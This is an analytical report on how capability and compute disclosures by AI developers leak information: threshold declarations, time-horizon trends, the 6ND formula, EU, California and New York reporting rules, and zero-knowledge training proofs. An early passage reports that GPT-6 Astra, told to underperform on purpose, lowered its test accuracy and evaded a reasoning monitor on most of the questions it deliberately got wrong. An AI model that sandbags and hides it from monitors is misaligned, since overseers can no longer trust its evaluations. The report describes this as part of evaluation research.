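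According to OpenAI, Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning systems with strong protections. Yet OpenAI's own experts watched the model break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two sets of tests used different targets, and Irregular's ran without public internet access, while OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents. The model took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. A verifier who had only Irregular's results could reasonably have reached a different verdict.

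OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, because better prompting, longer runs or further training might bring out more ability. It is therefore safer to conclude that a model is above a threshold than that it is not, provided that the model did not succeed by cheating or remembering the answers. Unlike a count of training operations, a test score also depends on the model's cooperation, because the model can deliberately underperform. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model had deliberately got wrong.

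### Levels that companies declare

Companies' safety policies set levels of capability, and deciding whether a model has reached one takes judgment. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It is also at that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. No test score corresponds exactly to "many" systems or to a "new" kind of attack.

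On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then unreleased. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

"Cannot rule out" is compatible with a value on either side of the line, so it leaks less about the level than a verified "above" would. But rivals still learned from it, 27 days before the release, that OpenAI had a model close to or above the line. Allowing a third answer also raises the maximum leakage, because an observer's expected gain can then triple instead of only double.

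OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. On one self-improvement test, a set of 41 real bugs from the company's research, the model scored 78%, which OpenAI reports was below its threshold for High. Publishing an exact score with a verdict therefore reveals information about the threshold as well as the model, in this case that the threshold is above 78%.

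Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* likewise lists capability thresholds that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace rare expert talent. These judgments place the model between the two thresholds. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research and that its ability in this area was comparable to Claude Mythos 5's. Anything an observer later learns about one model's ability in this area therefore applies roughly to the other.

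Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk assessments than earlier versions did, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary. The company tests several snapshots of a model before it reaches a single determination. If it publishes only the determination, an observer has no pass rate to work backward from and doesn't know the rule the company used to weigh the evidence. An outside verifier also can't easily check the determination.

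In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

### From a dated declaration to an unreleased model

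A declaration that a model has passed a threshold goes out of date as the developer trains better models, but an observer who knows how fast models improve can update it. METR publishes a trend in time horizons that suits this purpose. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

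Suppose a developer reports every month on its best internal model and first declares a time horizon above 16 hours on 1 June. As with the crossing dates for compute, the delay since the last report limits the overshoot. One month's growth at this rate is 21%, so the horizon is between 16 and about 19 hours. The developer then releases nothing and answers no more questions. If T is the threshold, t the time since the crossing and d the doubling time, the observer's estimate is

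T · 2^(t/d).

On 1 December that gives 16 × 2^(6/3.6), or about 51 hours.

The estimate depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for 2019 to 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a later METR estimate of 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. The table starts from exactly 16 hours.

| Doubling time | Estimate after 6 months | Estimate after 12 months |
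|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 51 hours | 161 hours |
| 129 days | 43 hours | 114 hours |
| 196 days | 31 hours | 58 hours |

A single company may also depart from the general trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites METR's estimate that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If those factors applied to a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months, it could grow 2.2-fold to 5.9-fold over the next six months.

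Individual measurements are often less certain than the trend. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, which equals a year of growth at the latest rate. Metavert notes that METR corrected its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. METR also judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

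Some of these errors cancel out if the declaration and the trend use the same tasks, tools and scoring. If the developer gets better performance from its model than METR would, the model will pass the 16-hour threshold on the developer's tests while METR would still measure less. An observer who treats the declaration as a METR measurement will overestimate every later model.

OpenAI's Critical rating is harder to project forward because it isn't on a numerical scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A doubling of FLOP is the same at any size, but a rise from 62% to 65% may take a small improvement on one test and a large one on another. An observer could infer from GPT-6 Astra's rating that its successors would probably be Critical too, but not how far above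 the threshold they would be. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at its launch in November.

### Tests that every new model passes

Saturated tests, on which the best models already score close to the maximum, also provide little information about how far a model is above a threshold. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported results from a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. According to AISI, the results support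 the Critical rating.

Twelve successes in twelve runs show, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is above 78%. They set no upper limit and can't distinguish the two models by success rate. The models do differ in time and cost. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A developer that attested only that the task was solved would keep that difference private.

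Chance is a more plausible explanation for earlier results on an easier AISI network. Claude Mythos Preview completed that network in 3 of AISI's 10 attempts, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With a threshold of 50%, the answer would have changed from "not above" to "above". But if the nine successes were divided at random between the two sets of ten attempts, the newer version would get six or more about 18% of the time, so an observer who treated the change as the date when capability crossed the threshold could easily be wrong.

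Replacing a saturated test restores some information but can bring back sampling error. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the flaws in training and built another test from 20 recent flaws. On a 20-item test, the score of a model with a true success rate of 62% would have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

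New tests are also slow and expensive to build. Constantin reports that AISI's network took five months to design, build and secure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. This expense gives developers some protection against observers trying to work out a true rate from repeated tests, since 100 fresh tests of 400 tasks each need 40,000 tasks. A verifier could afford 40,000 short questions that a computer can generate and mark, but not 40,000 day-long tasks.

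## Inference from linked quantities, public estimates and silence

When another test of the same ability would cost too much, an observer can ask about something related. A model's training compute, its size, the amount of text it was trained on and its pretraining loss all constrain one another. An observer may therefore be able to work out a precise figure by combining a developer's vague answers about each of them.

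### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that make up its training text. If the model is dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token, its training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, which is two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counts compute this way. It leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the others, because attention typically took less than 10% of the total for the models in the paper.

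Llama 3.1 405B provides a test. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reports 3.8×10^25 FLOP and 15.6 trillion tokens, so

N ≈ 3.8×10^25 / (6 × 15.6×10^12) ≈ 406 billion.

The true number is 405 billion. The close agreement is partly luck, since Meta rounded both figures and the unrounded ones could have given anything from 399 to 413 billion. Meta may also have used the same formula to calculate its compute, in which case the match reflects how developers count compute and doesn't test the formula's accuracy. Either way, a rival with the other two figures could have worked out the model's size.

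D counts a token each time the model trains on it. A developer that trains on 7.8 trillion tokens twice has the same D as one that trains on 15.6 trillion once, so an observer who has only an attestation about dataset size must guess the number of passes to estimate D.

In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters process any given token, and N has to be the number of these active parameters. For example, *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. With 17 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would make it 31 times too high.

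The formula fits reinforcement learning poorly. In this later stage, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The developer must generate those attempts, at about 2N operations per token, before training on them at 6N. If it generates four tokens for every one it trains on, it uses 14N operations per training token instead of 6N, and outsiders seldom know the ratio. A figure for total compute therefore gives only an upper limit on 6ND. Suppose a run used 6×10^25 FLOP in all and 20 trillion tokens of text. The model has about 500 billion active parameters if reinforcement learning used almost none of that compute, and 250 billion if it used half.

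Pretraining loss can't be used to estimate reinforcement learning compute because, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Someone who inferred capability from loss alone would have missed the improvement.

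### Wide ranges with a small overlap

The relation between the three quantities is easiest to see on a chart with parameters along the bottom and tokens up the side, both on logarithmic scales. A claim about parameters confines the model to a vertical strip and a claim about tokens to a horizontal one. Because

log C ≈ log 6 + log N + log D,

a claim about compute is a diagonal strip. The model has to lie where all three overlap, and that area can be small even if every strip is wide. Here is what happens if attestations put each of Llama's figures in a range whose top is more than twice its bottom.

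| Quantity | Range from its own attestations | Range after combining all three |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 to 450 billion | 375 to 450 billion |
| Tokens | 7 to 16 trillion | 13.3 to 16 trillion |
| Compute | 3.6 to 8×10^25 FLOP | 3.6 to 4.3×10^25 FLOP |

Each range shrinks to a width of 20%. Three of the six bounds do all the work: that the model has at most 450 billion parameters, that it had at most 16 trillion tokens, and that training took more than 3.6×10^25 FLOP. None of these looks dangerous, because each leaves the quantity unlimited in one direction. A developer might give them to three different agencies without noticing that together they fix all three quantities to within a factor of

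6 · N_max · D_max / C_min,

which is 1.2 here.

How much the compute answer leaks depends on what the observer already knows. If the observer knows the first two ranges and considers every point in the rectangle they form on the chart equally likely, the answer "above 3.6×10^25" rules out 97.5% of that rectangle and leaks 5.3 bits. The answer "above 10^25" would have ruled out about 2% and leaked 0.03 bits. A developer that logged leakage separately for each quantity would miss this, because the amount leaked depends on how close the compute threshold is to the corner of the rectangle.

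The formula's own error widens the range for parameters, from 20% to 32% if attention could add up to 10% to the compute.

An observer who knows how developers plan their runs can estimate a model's size from its training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that a developer with a bigger compute budget should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. An observer who assumes that ratio can calculate the parameter count N from the compute C alone, since C ≈ 120·N². For Llama this gives 563 billion parameters, which is 39% too high. Meta's own rule, which the Llama Team fitted to small runs of up to 10^22 FLOP, gives a much closer figure of 402 billion from the compute budget alone.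 A rival who had obtained that rule could therefore have estimated the model's size closely from a compute attestation, while the published ratio would have allowed only a rough estimate.

Even the right rule works only for models trained according to it. Meta deliberately trained its smaller models for longer than the rule recommends, and the 8-billion-parameter version used nearly 1,900 training tokens per parameter.

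A threshold on pretraining loss adds a strip with curved edges. Hoffmann and colleagues model the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where the constants come from fitting the formula to many runs. A bound on L rules out combinations of N and D just as a bound on compute does. But the constants depend on the developer's data and methods, so I would expect this strip to be the blurriest of the four for anyone outside the company.

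### Estimates from outside

Observers can also draw strips without help from the developer. Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models, and its *Estimation* explains how the organisation estimates training compute that a developer hasn't reported. Where possible, it counts operations with the formula above. Otherwise it multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, typically 30% to 50% for large runs. When it lacks the details for either method, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

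Because of that last method, a capability attestation also leaks information about compute. Estimates based on older models come out too high when training methods improve, because a newer model reaches the same score with fewer operations. Epoch AI suggests comparing only models of similar efficiency, but an outsider has to guess which those are.

An observer can also estimate a cluster's size from its electricity use. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power by multiplying the chip's power, 700 watts for an H100, by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by about 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. That makes 1,376 watts per chip. An observer who learned that a site drew 22.5 megawatts for training could therefore infer about 16,400 H100s, which is the number Meta used for Llama at its peak. At the speed the Llama Team reports, 4×10^14 useful operations a second per chip,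 they would need 67 days to do 3.8×10^25 FLOP. If dated attestations have already revealed the cluster's speed, the observer can check it against the power draw.

Spending is much less informative about a single run. You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour and the same speed per chip, that would buy about 7×10^27 FLOP, a ceiling 70 times a 10^26 threshold. But if an attestation shows that a run used at most 10^26 FLOP, a rival can conclude that the run cost no more than about 1.4% of that quarter's spending and that nearly all the money went elsewhere.

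Epoch AI labels its estimates Confident, Likely or Speculative, and expects the true value to be within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively, nine times out of ten. Suppose it had estimated a model's compute at 2×10^26 FLOP, and the developer then proved that the figure was at most 10^26. The table assumes that the observer's initial belief is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

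| Label of the estimate | New middle estimate (10^25 FLOP) | New 90% range (10^25 FLOP) | Leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 7.6 | 3.9 to 9.8 | 2.7 |
| Likely | 4.8 | 1.0 to 9.4 | 1.7 |
| Speculative | 3.1 | 0.3 to 9.0 | 1.4 |

The attestation gives only an upper bound, so the lower bound comes from the outside estimate. The better that estimate was, the more the attestation surprises the observer, and the closer the observer's new guess is to the threshold.

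### Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models

Anthropic publicly corrected estimates of this kind when it stated that most of its 2026 Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan wrote that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The statement has the form of a voluntary threshold disclosure, though Anthropic attached no cryptographic proof.

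Saying that "most" models in a group are below a threshold implies that the median is below it too. If a rival was already sure that, of ten models, the four that used the least compute were below 10^26 FLOP, the statement adds only that at least two of the other six were as well. The remark about frontier models narrows down which ones, and probably leaked more than the count did.

Kaplan's comment that true values typically don't exceed public estimates is also a threshold disclosure, with each estimate serving as a threshold. Because he said "typically", any particular model could still exceed its estimate. But if outsiders now publish lower estimates and Anthropic comments again, they will have begun a binary search in which the outsiders choose the thresholds.

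Vladimir Nesov's reply in the discussion that backslashN started shows how one answer can change estimates of several linked quantities. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per active parameter. By the formula, that is 3.0×10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a run under 10^26 FLOP could have had at most 373 billion active parameters. Nesov thought that so small a model would fit Anthropic's prices only if the chips ran much less efficiently than previously assumed. The revised guess therefore changed several quantities at once, to 450 billion active parameters, 60 tokens per active parameter and a lower utilisation. That comes to 7.3×10^25 FLOP, which is under the threshold.

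The revision is still a guess, and it depends on Nesov being right that the statement covers those models. Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN cites, so pretraining may have used less compute than Nesov's new total. Even so, one sentence about compute led Nesov, an outsider, to revise estimates of a model's size, its training data and the efficiency of the chips.

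### What silence implies

A developer whose models had all stayed under 10^26 FLOP could have written "all" instead of "most", so a reader may suspect that at least one did not. Economists have a general form of this reasoning, called unraveling, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. They were writing about sellers who know the quality of their goods. For a developer facing a regulator that prefers low compute, the argument needs these premises:

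- The developer knows its own figure and can prove any true claim about it, at no cost, but can't prove a false one.
- The regulator knows that the developer could provide a proof.
- The developer wants the regulator's estimate to be as low as possible, and the regulator knows this.
- The developer decides whether to speak after it has seen its figure.
- The regulator draws the right conclusion from silence.

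Suppose five developers used 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5×10^25 FLOP for their runs, and a regulator knows these figures but not which developer each belongs to. If all five stay silent, the regulator's estimate for each is the average, 3×10^25. The developers at 1 and 2 can lower the regulator's estimate of their compute by proving their figures. The average for those still silent then rises to 4, so the developer at 3 also benefits from proving its figure. That raises the average to 4.5, and the developer at 4 does the same. The developer at 5 gains nothing by disclosing, but the regulator can identify it because it is the only one still silent.

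With a single threshold, the process takes one step. Every developer below the threshold proves it, so readers can infer that any developer who stays silent is above it. A voluntary scheme would then leak exactly as much as a compulsory one. In practice, several of the premises fail for AI developers.

Proof has a cost. Suppose the figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units of 10^24 FLOP, and that giving a proof is as unwelcome to the developer as a rise of c units in the regulator's estimate. If developers above some level x keep quiet, the regulator's estimate for them is halfway between x and 100. A developer exactly at x doesn't mind which it does when

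x + c = (x + 100) / 2, so x = 100 − 2c.

With c = 10, developers above 80 stay silent, and the regulator learns only that their figures are between 80 and 100. With c above 50, no developer proves anything. A range proof on an already verified figure is easy to produce, but verifying the figure may be expensive, and letting rivals see the result may do the developer serious commercial harm.

OpenAI has acknowledged the second kind of drawback. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November 2026 that publishing the company's pretraining losses gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Outsiders soon used the data, which covered 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining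 loss*, found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

The regulator may also not know whether a proof exists. Let p be the chance that the figure is not above the threshold and q the chance that the developer is able to prove it. If every developer that can give a favourable proof does so, then

P(above | silence) = (1 − p) / (1 − p·q).

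With p = 80%, the prior probability of "above" is 20%. Silence raises it to 33% if half of developers could provide a proof, and to 83% if 95% could. Silence therefore reveals little while few developers can prove their compute, but it would reveal far more if attestation tools became standard, even about a developer that had never agreed to use them.

If a developer has a policy of never answering, outsiders learn nothing about the figure from its silence. In the example, they still put the chance of "above" at 20%. But the developer has to adopt the policy before it knows its figure and keep to it even when the figure is favourable, and outsiders have to believe that it will. The same holds for refusals by an automatic system that limits queries.

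Developers also have more than one audience. Low compute may reassure a regulator but disappoint an investor who takes it as a sign of a small budget. Neither "above" nor "not above" is then clearly the favourable answer. Kaplan's statement may have pleased both audiences, since it described frontier models trained with relatively little compute, but backslashN took it as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters.

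The exchange over pretraining loss looks a little like unraveling. When OpenAI published its figures, Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic published its own curve less than two weeks after OpenAI's post, and Kaplan described this as responding in kind. Both companies gave safety as their reason, so the episode doesn't show that either feared what others would infer from its silence, but it does make silence harder to maintain. If Anthropic publishes no comparable statement about the compute of its 2027 models, observers may well conclude that most of them passed 10^26 FLOP.

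## What current reporting rules and verification designs disclose

A developer can stay silent only where no law requires it to report. In the European Union, the developer of a large enough model has to notify the regulator. A developer that follows a voluntary code also records the model's training compute to two significant figures. The regulator can request that figure, so it doesn't need to find it by binary search. Rivals, customers and other authorities see much less, so they are the ones who could gain by combining small disclosures.

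### The European threshold

The EU AI Act's first formal amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), left the compute threshold in place. The amended text, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classed as having systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

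A dated notification based on compute discloses that a model's training compute exceeds, or will exceed, 10^25. The date reveals less than the crossing dates in monthly reports, because a provider usually knows the planned size of a run before it starts and could therefore notify at any time from the planning stage to two weeks after the crossing. The provider must also include the information needed to demonstrate that the model meets the condition. A range proof on a verified total could in principle do that without revealing the figure, but a provider without such a proof would probably have to show its calculation.

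The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A listing leaks more when observers didn't expect the company's model to be above the threshold. An observer who was already 95% sure about a leading developer's new model learns 0.07 bits from its listing, while one who gave a little-known company's model a 10% chance of being above the threshold learns 3.3 bits. The Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities or impact, so a listing doesn't prove that the model's compute was above the threshold. Some models above the threshold may also be missing from the list, because a provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

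Combining the list with other public statements can narrow the range of a model's possible compute. If a 2026 Claude model is listed because of its compute, and is among the majority that Anthropic says took under 10^26 FLOP, its compute is known to within a factor of ten. Changing the threshold could also narrow the range. The Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the technology. If the Commission raised the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP, models that dropped off the list would probably lie between the old threshold and the new one.

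### Exact figures for some readers and ranges for others

Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* dates the chapter to 10 July 2025. The chapter's *Model Documentation Form* has different entries for the Commission's AI Office (which supervises these models), national authorities, and downstream providers that build the model into their own products.

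| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | two significant figures | order of magnitude | nothing |
| Parameters | two significant figures | one of eight ranges | one of eight ranges |
| Amount of training data | two significant figures | one significant figure | nothing |
| Training time | days and chip-days, one significant figure | one of four ranges | nothing |
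| Energy used in training | two significant figures | two significant figures | nothing |
| Compute for a sample task after training | two significant figures | two significant figures | nothing |

Downstream providers receive their entries without having to ask. The AI Office must request the other entries, for itself or on behalf of a national authority, and may request only those strictly necessary for a stated purpose. Recipients must keep the information confidential. These protections are legal, so they depend on every holder obeying the law and keeping its files secure. A provider based outside the EU normally also needs a representative inside it, who keeps another copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

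For Llama 3.1 405B, the AI Office's two significant figures would be about as precise as seven or eight well-chosen threshold answers. The office could also estimate the size of the cluster. The provider could report a run of 67 days on 16,400 chips, or about 1.1 million chip-days, as 70 days and 1 million chip-days. Those rounded figures would imply a cluster of between 12,700 and 23,100 chips.

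National authorities are supposed to see less, but the exact entries on their version of the form can undo the coarse ones. Suppose the sample task is generating 100,000 tokens, which is the form's own example. At two operations per parameter for each token, Llama's entry would be

2 × 405×10^9 × 10^5 = 8.1×10^16 FLOP.

An authority that reverses the calculation can narrow the parameter count to between 403 and 408 billion, although its form shows only a range of 100 to 500 billion. The form would list the training data as 2×10^13 tokens, which could mean anything from 15 to 25 trillion. The 6ND formula then gives a training compute of between 3.6×10^25 and 6.1×10^25 FLOP.

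The energy entry gives a tighter upper limit. At 1,376 watts per chip and 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the run would have used about 36,000 megawatt-hours. An authority that knew the chips were H100s, and allowed for a utilisation of 30% to 50%, would infer between 2.8 and 4.7×10^25 FLOP. The two estimates overlap between 3.6 and 4.7×10^25, a range about 30% wide. The compute entry alone would have given only the order of magnitude. Attention and mixture-of-experts designs would make the calculation rougher, as they do for the 6ND formula. The AI Office could prevent most of this leakage by considering what an authority already holds before passing on another item.

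The Act also requires every provider to publish a summary of its training content, using the AI Office's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The summary is meant mainly to help copyright holders, so it concentrates on where the data came from. The provider reports the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A reader who saw the top range and knew that the run took under 10^26 FLOP could conclude only that the model had fewer than 1.7 trillion active parameters.

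### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer that releases a new model above the threshold must publish a transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but these summaries aren't public.

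The law doesn't require a developer to publish its compute total, but publishing a report can still reveal whether a model crossed the threshold. If a developer publishes such reports only when the law requires them, the public can infer from each one that the model's compute was above 10^26 operations. A developer can avoid revealing this by publishing a report for every model.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June covered a model above that threshold only if its compute cost more than $100 million, so anyone who knew that the law covered such a model would also have known that its compute cost at least that much. Hochul signed the bill after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

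The European and American thresholds of 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 divide models into only four ranges, so the answers could leak at most 2 bits about a finished run even if all of them were public.

### A proof with a public running total

All of these rules rely on developers to report their own figures honestly. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to check a training run without seeing the model. They estimate that a working prototype is about 36 months away, and that the scheme would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training. It covers only the pretraining of dense models in a single data centre. The procedure has five parts:

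1. Before training, the developer writes a private specification of one training step, including the layers, the number format and the batch size. It publishes a hash that commits it to this specification, the starting weights and the dataset. It also commits to limits that it promises to respect, such as a maximum number of FLOP.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification.
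3. As training goes on, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results, linked in a chain so that it can't change them later. Separate devices on the network hash the data that passes between servers.
4. The auditor chooses steps to check once their hashes are fixed. For each one, the developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the calculation and proves that the results match the hashes. The auditor checks a random sample of 4,605 entries in each table of results, which would almost certainly expose an error affecting 1% of them.
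5. Each step proof also updates a running total of compute and shows that it is within the promised limit.

If F(t) is the total after step t, F_step the compute in that step and F_max the limit, the proof establishes that

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step and F(t) ≤ F_max.

The specification stays private, but F(t), the total compute used through step t, is public and reveals far more than the limit does. Suppose a run of Llama's size, 3.8×10^25 FLOP, has 100,000 equal steps and a limit of 10^26 FLOP. The limit leaks 1 bit to an observer who started with the 128 equally likely ranges. When the auditor checks step 5,000, the proof shows a total of 1.9×10^24 FLOP, or 3.8×10^20 per step. Because the number of steps is also public in this design, the auditor can multiply by 100,000 to get the compute of the whole run when only 5% of the training is done.

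When repeated checks leak information about compute, the leak comes from the number published with each pass. An honest developer passes every check, so an auditor who trusts the developer learns nothing from another pass alone. Peigné and colleagues give an example of an audit with more than 10,000 checks.

The running total could also expose much of the architecture. Peigné and colleagues say that an auditor can infer only the number of layers and the model's approximate scale. But they also let developers promise a limit on tokens, and suggest a running count for any such quantity. With a public token count, the 6ND formula would again give about 406 billion parameters for Llama. A common rule of thumb for models of this type is

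parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²,

where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Llama has 126 layers, so the auditor would estimate a width of about 16,400. The true figure is 16,384. Such a close match is partly luck, because the factor of 12 varies from one design to another.

The auditor might not need the token count, because the positions of the sampled entries become public after each check. If these positions are the real row and column numbers, the highest of 4,605 random columns will on average be three or four short of the model's width. The designers could probably avoid this by selecting the entries inside the proof, where the auditor can't see their positions.

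In their appendix on privacy, Peigné and colleagues claim only that an auditor learns nothing beyond the public transcript. They say the transcript contains public settings, the length of training, hashes, proof sizes, sampled positions and verdicts. They don't list the running total, although the protocol makes it public. Revealing the total doesn't contradict their zero-knowledge claim, because it is part of the public statement, as the specification was in the training proofs of Garg and colleagues.

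The developer could instead keep the running total inside a commitment. Each step proof would then display the previous commitment, a new one and the limit, and would establish three facts:

- The previous commitment contains F(t − 1).
- The new commitment contains F(t − 1) + F_step.
- The number in the new commitment is not above F_max.

The total can only rise, so the proof for the last step covers the whole run. Peigné and colleagues measure proof size in constraints, the elementary equations a proof must satisfy. The extra work of opening two short commitments would take a few hundred constraints, compared with 26 trillion for a proof of one complete training step. The table shows what the auditor could work out at step 5,000 in each version.

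| | Public total | Committed total |
|---|---|---|
| Compute so far | 1.9×10^24 FLOP | at most 10^26 FLOP |
| Compute of the whole run | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | at most 10^26 FLOP |
| Pace of training | FLOP per day | steps per day |

The number of steps would probably have to stay public. To catch a developer who trains for longer than declared, the auditor compares the declared steps with the exchanges that the network devices recorded. Steps per day reveal little about a cluster's speed to someone who doesn't know how much compute each step takes.

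The limit can still reveal the size of the developer's planned run. If the developer planned to use 3.8×10^25 FLOP and promised a maximum of 4×10^25, an observer who knew that it always left a margin of about 5% could estimate the planned size before training started. A promise to stay below 10^26, the threshold in American state law, would reveal only that the planned run was below that figure.

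### Why verifiers want more than a total

Even a perfectly verified compute total may not establish what a regulator wants to know. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a rule such as "fewer than X FLOP" may not capture the real goal, such as preventing harmful capabilities. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a limit on pretraining compute as one example, but only as a proxy. They would prefer a rule requiring an approved safety case for a model, but think the field doesn't yet understand safety well enough to work with such a rule. They add that agreements may later have to cover post-training and the use of finished models.

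Anthropic's statement strengthens this objection. If some models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, a regulator who checked only that threshold would have missed them. A regulator who accepts the objection will probably also ask about training data, reinforcement learning, test results and safeguards, and many of the answers will reveal information about compute.

Baker and colleagues propose running the detailed checks on a computer cluster that both sides have secured, where the verifier can't see the details. The developer would hand over its full model, data and code to the cluster. The verifier would supply and guard the machines, while someone the developer trusts would control the room around them, including the cables, the people leaving and anything they carried. The checks could then use a great deal of information while revealing little more than whether the developer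 had complied.

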